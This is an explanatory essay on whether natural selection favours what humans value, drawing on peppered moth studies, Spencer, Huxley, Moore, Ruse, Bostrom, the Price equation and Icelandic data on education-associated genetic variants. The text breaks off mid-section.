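# Does Natural Selection Favour What Humans Value?

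## What do "fitness" and "value" mean, and what is being claimed?

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some inherited variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace made the idea public in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. Biologists use it to explain why organisms suit their environments, such as why wolves that chase fast prey have long legs, and how a patch of light-sensitive tissue could become an eye through many small steps.

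Whether natural selection favours what humans value depends on what "fitness" and "value" mean. Both are words of praise in ordinary speech, but in biology fitness is a count of descendants, which can be high for things that nobody would praise. People often suppose that selection tends towards what is good, or at least towards what they would approve of, because its products include eyes, parental care and human beings.

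### What selection needs

Darwin began with the fact that organisms produce more offspring than survive. An oyster may release 114 million eggs in one spawn (Gregory 2009, *Understanding Natural Selection*), yet the number of oysters stays roughly level, so on average only two offspring per pair live to breed. If the survivors tend to differ from the rest in ways that they pass on, the next generation will differ systematically from the last, which would not happen if survival depended on chance alone.

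The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced this to three conditions, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, discusses his wording alongside several rivals:

1. Members of a population vary in some trait.
2. The variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

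All three matter. Suppose tall plants set more seed than short ones, but are tall only because they grew in a sunny spot. Their seedlings will be no taller than those of short plants, and the population's average height will not change.

The three-part summary works well for most purposes, but philosophers have found cases where its wording needs repair. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism, A and B, which always split into two copies of themselves, A every day and B every second day. Each individual has exactly two offspring, so the third condition fails on a literal reading, yet after ten days a single A will have 1,024 descendants and a single B will have 32. He treats the summary as an idealisation that ignores time. Samir Okasha raises a different problem, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. The parents with many offspring may not be the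 ones whose offspring resemble them, in which case all the conditions seem to hold but the population doesn't change. The Price equation, a formula with separate terms for selection and inheritance, helps to analyse such cases.

### Light moths and dark moths

The peppered moth of British woods has a pale speckled form and a dark one, and a single place in the genome determines which form a moth takes. During the Industrial Revolution, smoke killed the lichen on trees and blackened the bark, and dark moths became common. They have become rare again since about 1970, with cleaner air.

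The explanation is that birds eat the moths they can see. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, photographed museum specimens and scored how much each form would stand out to a bird, where a score near 1 means the bird cannot tell the moth from its background. For lightness, pale moths scored 1.8 against lichen and dark moths scored 6.6. Against plain bark, pale moths scored 8.6 and dark moths 3.1. They then pinned 500 artificial moths, with paper wings and pastry bodies, to lichen-covered trunks in unpolluted woodland. They estimated that 64% of the pale ones and 43% of the dark ones survived 48 hours.

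Live moths showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Michael Majerus released 4,864 in a Cambridgeshire garden over six years, and Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his results after his death (*Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, 2012). By four hours after sunrise, 100 of the 342 dark moths (29%) had disappeared, compared with 963 of the 4,522 pale ones (21%). Majerus saw birds take only about a quarter of the missing moths and presumed that predators ate the rest, which is reasonable because peppered moths seldom fly by day. Cook and colleagues estimated that the daily survival rate of dark moths was 91% of the rate for pale moths, with a range of 84% to 97%. In the wild population near Cambridge, the dark form fell from 12% of moths in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

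The arithmetic behind such a decline is short. A variant's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its own fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population:

p′ = p × w / w̄

Cook and colleagues estimate the disadvantage of dark moths at 0.1 to 0.2 per generation. At the upper figure, dark moths have a fitness of 0.8 where pale moths have 1. If the two forms start in equal numbers, the average fitness is 0.9, and the dark share falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9, or about 44%, in one generation. It is near 10% after ten generations and near 1% after twenty. If soot then covered the trees and the two fitness values were swapped, the dark share would rise back along the same curve.

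The bark changed colour during this history, but the dark moth flew as it always had and became neither a better nor a worse moth.

### What fitness measures

Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves in a given environment, relative to its rivals. Each part of that definition excludes something a reader might mistake for merit.

Because fitness is an expected quantity, the fitter variant can lose. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) revisits J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that, under simple assumptions, a new mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of establishing itself. A mutation with a 5% advantage therefore disappears about nine times in ten.

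Relative fitness, which compares a variant with its rivals, matters more for this question. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes it as "a property of two genotypes", so a variant has no relative fitness by itself. Relative fitness also doesn't show how a population is doing, since the fittest variant can belong to a population that is going extinct. Smith and colleagues point out that relative fitness can't be compared across populations, and that models built on it keep population size constant however low average fitness falls.

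Fitness depends on the environment. Smith and colleagues describe an annual plant whose seeds may sprout at once or wait in the soil. If every year is alike, plants whose seeds all sprout at once leave the most descendants. But if drought sometimes kills every seedling, that type dies out in the first such drought, and plants that hold some seeds back do better. Rivals are part of the environment too. In some species with two types, each does well only while it is rare, so they settle into a stable mixture in which both are equally fit.

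Gregory warns that "fitness" does not mean strength or health as such. A trait that lengthens or eases an animal's life adds nothing to its fitness unless it also affects how many offspring the animal leaves.

### A process without aims

People nevertheless speak of what nature "wants", a habit that starts early. Gregory cites research in which children explained that rocks are pointy to stop animals sitting on them. Adults do something similar when they describe bacteria as learning to outsmart antibiotics. He corrects this by describing the process literally. Some bacteria in a large population happen to carry genes that let them survive the drug. They keep dividing while the others die, and eventually most of the bacteria are their descendants. This requires no learning or intention. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection cannot make a trait more common just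 because it will be useful later.

"Nature wants offspring" means only that variants which left more offspring became more common. Similarly, "selection favours a variant" means that the variant's expected share of the population is rising. Organisms themselves need not aim to leave offspring, and human motives are plainly not just a wish for descendants.

### Ideas, firms and software

The three conditions do not refer to genes. Richard Dawkins proposed that they also cover "memes", units of culture that people copy from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the mammalian immune system as another candidate, but notes that how far the theory extends beyond organisms is open to dispute. It makes sense to check the conditions case by case.

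Ideas often meet the conditions for natural selection. For example, people hold different versions of a story, those who hear a version repeat something close to it, and some versions are retold more often than others. The copying need not be exact. Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of the two generations do.

Firms meet the conditions for selection only in some cases. They do when a retailer models new branches on its best one, or competitors imitate it, because there is then variation, inheritance and unequal copying. A recession that only bankrupts the weaker half of an industry involves survival without reproduction. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and regards it as part of selection but not the whole of it. Software meets the conditions wherever people or programs copy it with changes and some versions are copied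 more than others.

People revise ideas and programs on purpose, whereas mutation is blind. Godfrey-Smith thinks selection can also work on directed variation, though it may then explain less of the outcome, since the people who did the revising are partly responsible for it.

Success in these cases is measured by the number of copies of the idea or program, and the people who carry it may gain nothing. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain spreads because of the threat. Similarly, some genes get into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs and so spread without helping the organism that carries them.

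### What people value, and what they deem favourable

A valued trait is one that people would, on informed reflection, want to exist. They may want it for its own sake, as most people want kindness, or for the good it does, as they want a working immune system. The trait need not benefit people, since someone can want a hen's life to go well for the hen's sake.

People judge what is favourable more quickly, based on what they can see at the time. A gardener may be delighted with a fast-spreading creeper in its first summer and think again once it has smothered the hedge. Nobody likes having a fever, but a person who learns that it can help the body fight infection may not want to lose the capacity for it altogether.

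Informed reflection is an idealisation, and nobody has completed it. Two people with the same facts might reflect for years and still disagree about whether ambition is worth having. If so, whether selection for ambition counts as selection for something "humans value" depends on whose settled view is used. For many other traits, people agree widely enough to say what humans value; hardly anyone, on reflection, wants more childhood disease, for example.

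A proxy is something measurable that is selected for in place of the thing wanted. For example, a university that wants able students admits those with high exam marks, and gets people who are good at exams, most of whom are able. Natural selection has no goal, so strictly speaking it has no proxy. But a person who treats the spread of a trait as a sign of its worth is using the number of copies as a proxy for value, and it is reasonable to ask how closely the two are correlated.

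### Three claims

Someone who holds that evolution favours the good may mean any of these:

- The matching claim: selection favours whatever humans deem favourable.
- The track-record claim: selection has so far tended to produce things that humans value.
- The endorsement claim: whatever selection favours is good, because selection favours it.

These claims need different support, and one can accept the track-record claim without accepting either of the other two. People can easily slide from one claim to another, however. A person might admire the eye, conclude that selection makes admirable things, and then treat what selection makes as the standard for what to admire.

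The matching claim is a generalisation about the world, so a single clear counterexample defeats it. Antibiotic resistance is one, since selection strongly favours it in hospitals but the patients and doctors there do not. A defender could reply that human approval is itself part of the environment. Human preferences do affect fitness where people decide which animals breed, and Godfrey-Smith sees no deep division in biology between natural and artificial selection. But people also change fitness in ways unrelated to their preferences. Their chimneys made the dark form of the peppered moth more common, and the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s made it rarer again. People's opinion of moths had nothing to do with either change.

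Evidence for the track-record claim would have to be historical, and it is hard to collect. A fair count must include tapeworms as well as eyes, and it needs some way of weighing one against the other. It also needs a comparison, because "tended to produce" means little without an idea of what would have happened otherwise. The count is also biased by who can make it, since only creatures capable of valuing things can ask the question. They will always find that selection in their lineage has produced at least one thing they prize, namely creatures like themselves. Selection also partly shaped their tastes, so some agreement between what it produces and what they value is unsurprising. Even a good record would not settle what selection will produce next. As Gregory stresses, adaptations fit the conditions that past generations met. Those conditions can change, as they did in Manchester when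 cleaner air removed the advantage of dark wings in moths.

The endorsement claim is about what makes things good, so counting moths or tapeworms can't provide evidence for or against it. Dark moths left more offspring, but this makes a wood with more dark moths a better wood only if leaving more offspring is good, which is the point in dispute. The claim's consequences can be a reason to doubt it. It implies that dark wings were good in 1900 and bad by 2000, and that a resistant infection spreading through a ward is good for as long as it spreads. Someone could accept all this without contradiction. They could even define "good" as "favoured by selection", but the endorsement claim would then be true by definition and would give nobody a reason to want what selection produces.

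## Does the survival of the fittest mean the survival of the best?

The phrase "survival of the fittest" makes the endorsement claim sound almost obvious, since the fittest person for a job is usually the best one. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined it in his *Principles of Biology* (1864) after reading Darwin. His argument has a gap, but it was more careful than the view people often attribute to him, that success in the struggle for life is the same as merit.

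### What Spencer meant by "fittest"

In 1872 James Martineau attacked the theory of evolution in a journal article. He wrote that competition requires the possibility of a better or worse outcome, and that this implies a world arranged in advance for progress. He described the theory as the "survivorship of the better". Spencer replied in *Mr. Martineau On Evolution* that the phrase was Martineau's, and that he himself had chosen "fittest" because "better" would have been false.

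Spencer's evidence came from parasites. He argued that size, strength and sagacity reduce a species' fertility, so a species that doesn't need them gains by losing them and breeding faster. He thought this explained why so many parasites were "degraded forms of higher types". He also believed that there were more species of parasites than of all other animals put together. If so, species very often survive by becoming what people regard as inferior.

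*Will the Real Herbert Spencer Please Stand Up?*, a modern defence of Spencer, treats "fit" in his work as a value-free term. It is right about the word itself, because Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", denied in print that the phrase meant the survival of the best.

### Why he expected people to improve

Spencer's optimism came from an older idea, which he published eight years before *On the Origin of Species*. *Social Statics* (1851) has a chapter called "The Evanescence of Evil", which opens with an argument along these lines:

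1. All evil comes from a poor fit between a creature's constitution and its conditions.
2. The creature, its conditions or both keep changing until the fit is complete.
3. Evil therefore tends to disappear.

Spencer meant the first premise to cover everything from a shrub in poor soil to a headache. He included unhappiness, such as an emigrant's homesickness or the misery of a person stuck in a job they dislike. He supported the second premise by citing greyhounds that people had taken to the high Andes. The dogs ran out of breath in the chase at first, but over generations they acquired better lungs.

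In *Good and Bad Conduct*, a chapter of *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer developed the idea that social life was another set of conditions to which people could adapt. People who live close together need to act in ways that let each of them live fully without preventing the others from doing so, and preferably help the others do so. He thought conduct was evolving in this direction, away from fighting and towards industry and mutual aid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, he held that progress was a necessity.

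Spencer's vision is humane, but his 1851 argument is not about natural selection. He says greyhounds' lungs improve because the dogs need better lungs, and he doesn't mention some dogs leaving more pups than others. Natural selection doesn't guarantee that a population will develop the traits it needs, and a population that lacks useful mutations may die out.

Another problem, unrelated to biology, is that a mismatch between people and their conditions can be removed by changing either one. One of Spencer's examples is a kind-hearted man distressed by the sight of misery. His distress would end if there were less misery, but also if he stopped caring. Bereaved mothers, another of his examples, could adapt by ceasing to grieve. Both changes would improve the fit, but few would call the man's hardening the disappearance of an evil.

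### Good conduct as "more evolved" conduct

By 1879 Spencer had a fuller moral theory, which began with how people ordinarily use the words "good" and "bad". People call a knife good if it cuts well and an umbrella bad if it lets the rain in, so calling something good means that it serves its end well. Spencer thought human conduct has three main ends: keeping oneself alive, raising children, and helping other people to live, or at least not preventing them. He argued that evolution moves conduct towards achieving all three together, so the conduct people call good is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

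Spencer attached a condition to this apparent endorsement. He argued that anyone who calls life-preserving acts good assumes that life is worth living, and that optimists and pessimists alike decide this by asking whether life brings more pleasure than pain. To show that pleasure was the real standard, he imagined a world in which gashes and bruises felt pleasant and left people better able to work, and asked whether anyone there would object to assault. On this view, evolution deserves approval only because, and only as long as, it leads to more pleasure than pain.

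So Spencer's view was closer to the track-record claim, though he added a confident forecast. He also didn't equate "more evolved" with "fitter". A tapeworm is fit, but its conduct isn't highly evolved in his sense, because it does nothing to further the lives of other tapeworms or its host.

His claim that evolution tends towards the longest and fullest individual life is harder to defend. It fits badly with his own example of parasites, and selection does not favour long life as such.

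### Fittest for which conditions?

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public champion, attacked the phrase "survival of the fittest" in his May 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He observed that "fittest" suggests "best", which has a moral flavour, but that fitness in nature depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, plants might become increasingly stunted until the fittest survivors were lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the tiny organisms that turn snow red. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle. The Spectator, reviewing the lecture that month, quoted the passage about lichens with approval.

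Like the peppered moth, but on a larger scale, this example counts against the matching claim, since hardly anyone would prefer a Britain of lichens. But Spencer could have agreed with it, having made much the same point twenty-one years earlier, using parasites as his example. It is mainly an argument against people who treated the struggle for existence as a guide to policy. Huxley complained that his contemporaries were seriously debating whether a community may make a member contribute to its upkeep.

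Huxley's deeper argument was that explaining how moral and immoral feelings arose gives no new reason to prefer one to the other. He accepted that moral feelings had probably evolved, but pointed out that immoral feelings had too, so the thief and the murderer "follow nature" as much as the philanthropist does. He compared this with the sense of beauty, which biologists might one day explain without making anything more or less beautiful.

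Huxley then claimed that virtue is "in all respects" opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence, and that societies make moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", his name for nature's way of working. This is much harder to believe. If moral feelings evolved, some of them probably helped the people who had them, and Huxley gave no reason to rule this out. The American philosopher John Dewey, in a reply also called *Evolution and Ethics*, pointed to expressions in the lecture that he thought showed Huxley had not meant the opposition as a break with his earlier evolutionary views. The points about lichens and thieves hold whether or not virtue and success are opposed.

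### The missing step

In "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore examined Spencer's reasoning. Like Huxley ten years earlier, he imagined the earth cooling until humans died out and a species they consider far lower survived. Darwin's theory would explain that result just as well as it explains the rise of humans. Moore concluded that "survival of the fittest" means "merely the survival of the fittest to survive". Biologists can use the theory to work out which causes produce which effects, but not whether those effects are good.

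Moore also recorded that people of his time applied this confusion to human races. They supposed that "higher" races tended to outlive "lower" ones, and gave themselves and Native Americans as the example. Moore wrote that the fact behind this belief was that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

Moore mainly objected that Spencer had skipped a step. Spencer argues at length that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, then claims to have shown that they have "ethical sanction", as if the two were the same. Moore attributed this to what he called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of treating "good" as if it meant some natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. He believed that goodness was a unique quality that nobody could define.

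Even someone who thinks that "good" can be defined has to give a reason for defining it by evolution rather than by, say, happiness or justice.

Moore acknowledged that Spencer's main view seemed to be hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. On that view, more evolved conduct is better only if it brings more pleasure. Spencer thought he could establish this by showing that such conduct produces more life and that life is pleasant on balance, but Moore showed that this isn't enough. If 100 people enjoy 10 units of pleasure each and a population of 500 enjoys one unit each, the larger population has more life, all of it worth living, but half the total pleasure (500 units against 1,000), so a hedonist must prefer the smaller one. If Spencer preferred the larger one, he was valuing quantity of life for its own sake, which he had given no argument for doing.

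Moore called it a fallacy to think that people ought to move in the direction of evolution just because it is the direction of evolution. He saw no fallacy in holding that evolution has in fact been progress. But this is already a moral judgement, and whoever makes it needs a standard of value from somewhere else. Even if evolution has been progress overall, it doesn't follow that every change was an improvement, so each result has to be judged separately. Moore thought this left the theory of evolution with little to contribute to ethics, except to help people see what they can achieve and how.

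### Explaining moral beliefs without justifying them

Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, began as what he calls a fervent disciple of Moore and later became a leading defender of evolutionary ethics. In an essay for The New Atlantis, he accepts that nobody can derive values from facts and tries to defend evolutionary ethics without doing so.

Ruse starts with what people should do. Cooperation often benefits those who cooperate, because a share of something is better than nothing, and so natural selection has favoured it in many species. Biologists call any social behaviour that benefits others "altruism", even in ants. In humans, Ruse argues, selection produced this behaviour by giving people real moral feelings. In the resulting common-sense ethics, people should help others and not cheat, and they have stronger duties to their families than to strangers.

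He then asks why anyone should obey these rules, and answers that they have no objective justification. People feel that morality is objective because the feeling keeps them cooperating. If they could easily see through morality, they would begin to ignore it, and before long it would break down.

An obvious objection is that selection also gave people the ability to notice an approaching train, and nobody concludes that trains are unreal. Ruse answers that a creature which can't detect trains will die, so evolution would produce much the same belief about them by any route, whereas quite different moral codes could produce cooperation. He imagines people who think it a duty to hate their neighbours but get along because they know their neighbours feel the same. He calls this the Dulles system, after the American secretary of state who dealt with the communists in roughly this spirit in the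 1950s. He also quotes Darwin's suggestion that if humans lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

These examples would not persuade someone who thinks people can discover moral truths by reasoning, whatever feelings they start with. Ruse mentions one such thinker, the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that morality is a necessary condition of rational interaction. Whether an evolutionary origin should weaken confidence in moral beliefs is a separate dispute.

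But the argument counts against the endorsement claim. If selection could have produced dutiful hatred instead of neighbourly love, and either would have been adaptive, then being selected can't be what makes neighbourly love good. Rawls also kept the two questions separate. He thought natural selection probably explained the human sense of justice, but said he did not intend this as a justification of his theory.

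Ruse does not always keep to his own limits. He suggests that a Darwinian should admire vigour and the will to succeed, and should reject the view, which he attributes to Peter Singer, that people have equal obligations to everyone. Selection may well explain why parents put their own children first, but it can't show that Singer is wrong if facts about evolution justify nothing. On vigour, Ruse relies largely on novels by George Gissing and Edith Wharton in which people without drive end badly. These novels are evidence of what some writers admired after Darwin, but they give a reader who prefers the meek no reason to change their mind.

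### What the past record can show

Moore did not rule out the track-record claim, since he allowed that evolution might have been progress so far. People often infer from this claim that evolution will continue to be progress. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) calls this inference the Panglossian view, after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best.

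The case that the fittest are also the best rests on the history of life and culture. Life on Earth began without consciousness and now includes creatures with minds, language and reason. Over the past few centuries, cultural and technological change, which resembles biological evolution in some ways, has brought longer lives, more knowledge and much greater wealth. Bostrom is willing to call the overall trend "progress". However, even the trend towards complexity is disputed. Robert Wright argues for it and Stephen Jay Gould against it.

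Bostrom's first objection is that the progress may have been luck. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before any intelligent observers evolve. All observers will then be on the remaining 0.1%, looking back on an unbroken record of success. Bostrom calls this filtering of the evidence an observation selection effect.

The filter makes a large difference when the gloomy hypothesis is compared with a more hopeful one, in which life produces observers on 90% of the planets where it starts. A probe sent to a random planet where life had started would have a 0.9 chance of finding observers on the hopeful hypothesis and a 0.001 chance on the gloomy one, so finding them would favour the hopeful hypothesis by 900 to 1. But humans did not choose their planet at random. If the universe has enough planets for observers to appear somewhere on either hypothesis, anyone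 who asks will find that life on their own planet produced observers. This finding has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so it favours neither.

This reasoning assumes that somebody exists to ask the question. A person who counts their own existence as evidence will lean towards the hopeful hypothesis, because it implies that more observers exist.

The selection effect also excludes less evidence than it may seem to, because it covers only what had to happen for someone to be asking the question. People could wonder about their origins in 1700, so the longer lives of the past two centuries did not have to happen, and they do count as evidence. But two centuries is a short record, and people brought about most of that progress on purpose. Evidence from lineages that did not lead to humans would be more useful, since those lineages could have evolved differently and humans would still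 be here to ask the question. Bostrom says that getting round the selection effect would take a much more careful look at the details of evolutionary history, which he does not attempt.

He puts more weight on his second objection, that the good trend may not continue even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable. Moore made a similar point a century earlier, writing that natural selection is a law about what happens under given conditions, whereas the development from lower to higher forms happened at a particular time because the conditions were right. Under other conditions, the same law would produce decline or the end of humanity.

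Bostrom adds that things could go wrong without any decline in complexity. Competition might come to reward agents that had given up consciousness, or everything they enjoyed, while their technology and organisation kept advancing. He doesn't predict this, and concludes that people should be agnostic about where evolution leads.

The second objection is more secure because it doesn't depend on guesses about other planets. By itself, though, it shows only that the trend could stop, which is true of any trend. People reasonably trust some trends, particularly when they know the cause and expect it to last. A defender of the Panglossian view would therefore have to explain what has made selection favour valued traits in the past and why that cause should persist, rather than just cite the record again.

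### Deferring to the winners

Some people might accept an outcome they foresee to be bad because they think the winners, being fitter, deserve the world's resources more. Bostrom thinks few would say this openly, but he suspects the view survives in vaguer forms, such as deference to the "natural order" or the idea that might makes right. In reply, he imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter, but it would not follow that their victory was good.

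Fitness compares rival variants within one population, so a bacterium can't strictly be fitter than a horse. But the example still works if a deadly strain of the bacterium displaces its milder rivals and kills all the mammals in the process. That strain would be the fittest, and the outcome would be just as bad.

A person could still call the plague good, but even the philosophers most sympathetic to nature don't need to. Ruse describes a tradition, which he finds in Spencer, Julian Huxley, E. O. Wilson and more recently Robert J. Richards, that locates value in the natural world itself and holds that human values emerged from it through evolution. He no longer thinks this view silly, but he doesn't share it. He would protest if a mining company took the tops off the mountains at Stellenbosch in South Africa but would hardly care about another ugly factory in Gary, Indiana, so he suspects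 that he is reading his own values into the landscape. If the tradition is right, the plague destroys a great deal of nature's value.

The case is less simple when the winner is a mind instead of a microbe. Bostrom holds that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. In his view, a world where machines had replaced humans would not be worthless for that reason, but it would be worthless if none of the machines were conscious. One could therefore welcome such successors because they would be wise and happy, but their wisdom and happiness would be a reason to value them even if they had lost the competition.

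Someone who welcomes the winners of a competition just because they will win would have to explain why they wouldn't also welcome a plague that wins. If they instead take winning as a sign of wisdom or happiness, they would have to show that winning goes with these qualities in the competition in question, since it did not in the case of Spencer's parasites.

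## When does selection raise a trait that people value?

Selection raises a valued trait when individuals with more of it leave more offspring and the offspring inherit it. The theorist George Price expressed this as an equation in 1970. In terms of that equation, the Panglossian view requires valued traits to correlate with higher fitness in future conditions.

### The Price equation

*The general version of Hamilton's rule* gives the equation for the frequency of a gene. For any measurable trait z, it is:

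w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Dividing both sides by w̄ gives the change in the trait's average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is one individual's score on the trait, and z̄ is the average score in the population.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average number. (These are actual offspring, so luck plays a part, though in a large population it mostly evens out.)
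- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if individuals with high scores tend to leave more offspring than average, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a parent's score and the average score of its offspring. E(w × Δz) is the average, over all parents, of this difference multiplied by the parent's number of offspring.

The covariance term is the effect of selection. The last term, which biologists call transmission, covers every way offspring differ systematically from their parents.

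The derivation starts by multiplying each parent's number of offspring by those offspring's average score. Adding up the results gives the next generation's total score. The average is this total divided by the number of offspring, not the number of parents, because the population may have grown or shrunk. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* gives this as the reason for introducing average fitness. Subtracting the parents' average and rearranging gives the equation.

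*Price's equation made clear* describes the Price equation as a mathematical identity because it follows from definitions. It therefore holds for any population, but it doesn't predict anything until someone supplies the numbers.

None of the symbols stands for how much anyone values the trait. People's preferences affect the result only if they change who has offspring or what the offspring are like, as when parents teach their children.

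Suppose the trait is patience, and a population has three equal groups that score 1, 2 and 3. For simplicity, each offspring has one parent and the same score as that parent. If each individual leaves as many offspring as its score, one of every six offspring scores 1, two score 2 and three score 3. The average score rises from 2 to 14/6, or 2.33. The equation gives the same answer. The average of w × z is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or 4.67, and subtracting the product of the two averages (2 × 2) leaves a covariance of 0.67. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives a rise of 0.33.

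| Offspring left by those scoring 1, 2 and 3 | Covariance | Change in average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | +0.67 | +0.33 | 2.33 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

In the second row, patience declines because patient individuals leave fewer offspring, even though people may value it just as much as in the first row. In the third row, selection is strong but doesn't change the average, because it reduces both extremes. Someone who cared mainly about having a few exceptionally patient people around would still lose something, since their share halves from a third to a sixth.

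### What the offspring inherit

In the example, offspring were exact copies of their parents. If they instead inherit only half of a parent's distance from the average, the transmission term in the first row is −0.17, and patience rises by 0.17 instead of 0.33. If they inherit none of it, the two terms cancel and patience doesn't rise. Similarly, selecting plants that are tall only because they grew in the sun doesn't make the next generation taller.

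The transmission term can also outweigh selection. In the second row, selection lowers average patience by 0.33 per generation. If better schools made every child one point more patient than its parent, the average would instead rise by 0.67, to 2.67. People can therefore become more patient while selection acts against patience, so a historical rise in a valued trait doesn't show that selection favoured it.

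### Traits that travel together

A trait can covary positively with number of offspring without itself helping anyone to reproduce. In a hypothetical population, half the people resist some disease and leave three offspring each, while the other half leave one each. Kindness doesn't affect survival or fertility, but 70% of the resistant half are kind, compared with 50% of the rest. If offspring resemble their parents in both resistance and kindness, the kind share rises from 60% to 65% in one generation. Biologists call this effect correlated selection, and it would lower the kind share to 55% if the 70% and 50% figures were swapped.

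*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* applies the Price equation to pairs of traits like these, where one may affect the other. How long the association between the traits lasts depends on its cause. If the same gene affects both traits, they will keep rising or falling together. If separate genes are responsible, sexual reproduction reshuffles them, and the association weakens over generations unless something maintains it.

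Selection can spread a genetic variant even when it has an effect nobody would choose. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tracked genetic variants through the remains of 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East. One variant rose from almost nothing to about 20% of gene copies in the past 4,000 years. People with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The researchers attribute the rise to infections, and the variant presumably gave some protection against them.

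Selection can also benefit people by accident. People with two copies of a variant of the gene CCR5 are completely resistant to the main type of HIV. The variant's frequency rose from about 2% to 8% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, long before HIV infected humans. Akbari and colleagues think plague could have caused the rise, though they don't rule out other diseases.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

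The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930, and people sometimes take it as proof that selection always improves things. The Price equation shows where the idea comes from. If the trait z is fitness itself, its covariance with fitness is the variance of fitness, which can't be negative, so selection never pushes average fitness down.

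But the theorem applies only to fitness. In the patience example, the variance of fitness is 0.67 whether patient individuals leave the most offspring or the fewest, so selection raises average fitness by 0.33 in both cases. When they leave the fewest, average patience falls by 0.33.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that average fitness will rise. *The Price Equation Program* derives a similar result for a partial change, the part that comes from selection and passes to the next generation. A new disease, a worse climate or crowding can cancel that change. For example, oysters may have become better at surviving over millions of years without leaving any more surviving offspring on average.

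### Education and family size in Iceland

To apply the equation to living people, researchers need a measure of something heritable and a count of each person's children. Much of this work uses a polygenic score for education. Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much more or less schooling carriers of each genetic variant tend to have. A person's score is the sum of these small differences across all the variants they carry. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

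Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, combined such scores with Iceland's nearly complete family records for 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. Women who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. These differences are small, given that families averaged nearly three children.

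Because the score is measured in standard deviations, those differences are also the covariances in the Price equation. Dividing them by the average number of children, 2.84 for women and 2.73 for men, gives changes of −0.030 and −0.020. A child gets half its genes from each parent, so the expected change per generation is the average of the two, about −0.025 standard deviations, or roughly −0.009 per decade. People with high scores also have children later, so their lineages go through fewer generations per century. Allowing for this, Kong and colleagues calculated a fall of about 0.010 per decade.

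They checked this against the scores of 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. The raw decline was nearly twice as fast as calculated, but it was exaggerated because people with higher scores tend to live longer, so the oldest people available for testing had unusually high scores for their generation. Among those born from 1940 onwards, few of whom had died, the decline was 0.012 per decade, which agrees with the calculation within its margin of error.

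The same variants that are associated with longer life, less smoking and lower body mass were becoming rarer because their carriers had fewer children. Carriers of one variant on chromosome 17, for example, have less schooling on average, and other studies have associated the variant with a smaller space inside the skull, but in Iceland carriers had more children and had them earlier.

Most of the effect came from the timing of births. The relationship between women's scores and their number of children disappears if one leaves out children born when their mothers were 21 or younger. High scorers had fewer children in their twenties and made up for this after 30, but they did not make up for having fewer very early births.

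Time spent at school explains only part of this. Among women who had completed only the compulsory ten years, those with higher scores still tended to have fewer children. Men with higher scores also tended to have fewer children, but each extra year of education went with slightly more children once the researchers allowed for the score. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly captures a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification. This is a guess, but if they are right, selection was acting on something other than education.

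### Why test scores rose anyway

In a sample of 1,577 Icelanders, each standard deviation of the education score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points, which implies a genetic decline of 0.04 points per decade. The score captures only part of the inherited influence on education, so Kong and colleagues also extrapolated to all of it and estimated a decline of 0.3 points per decade. The larger estimate assumes that the unmeasured variants affect fertility and IQ in the same way as the measured ones.

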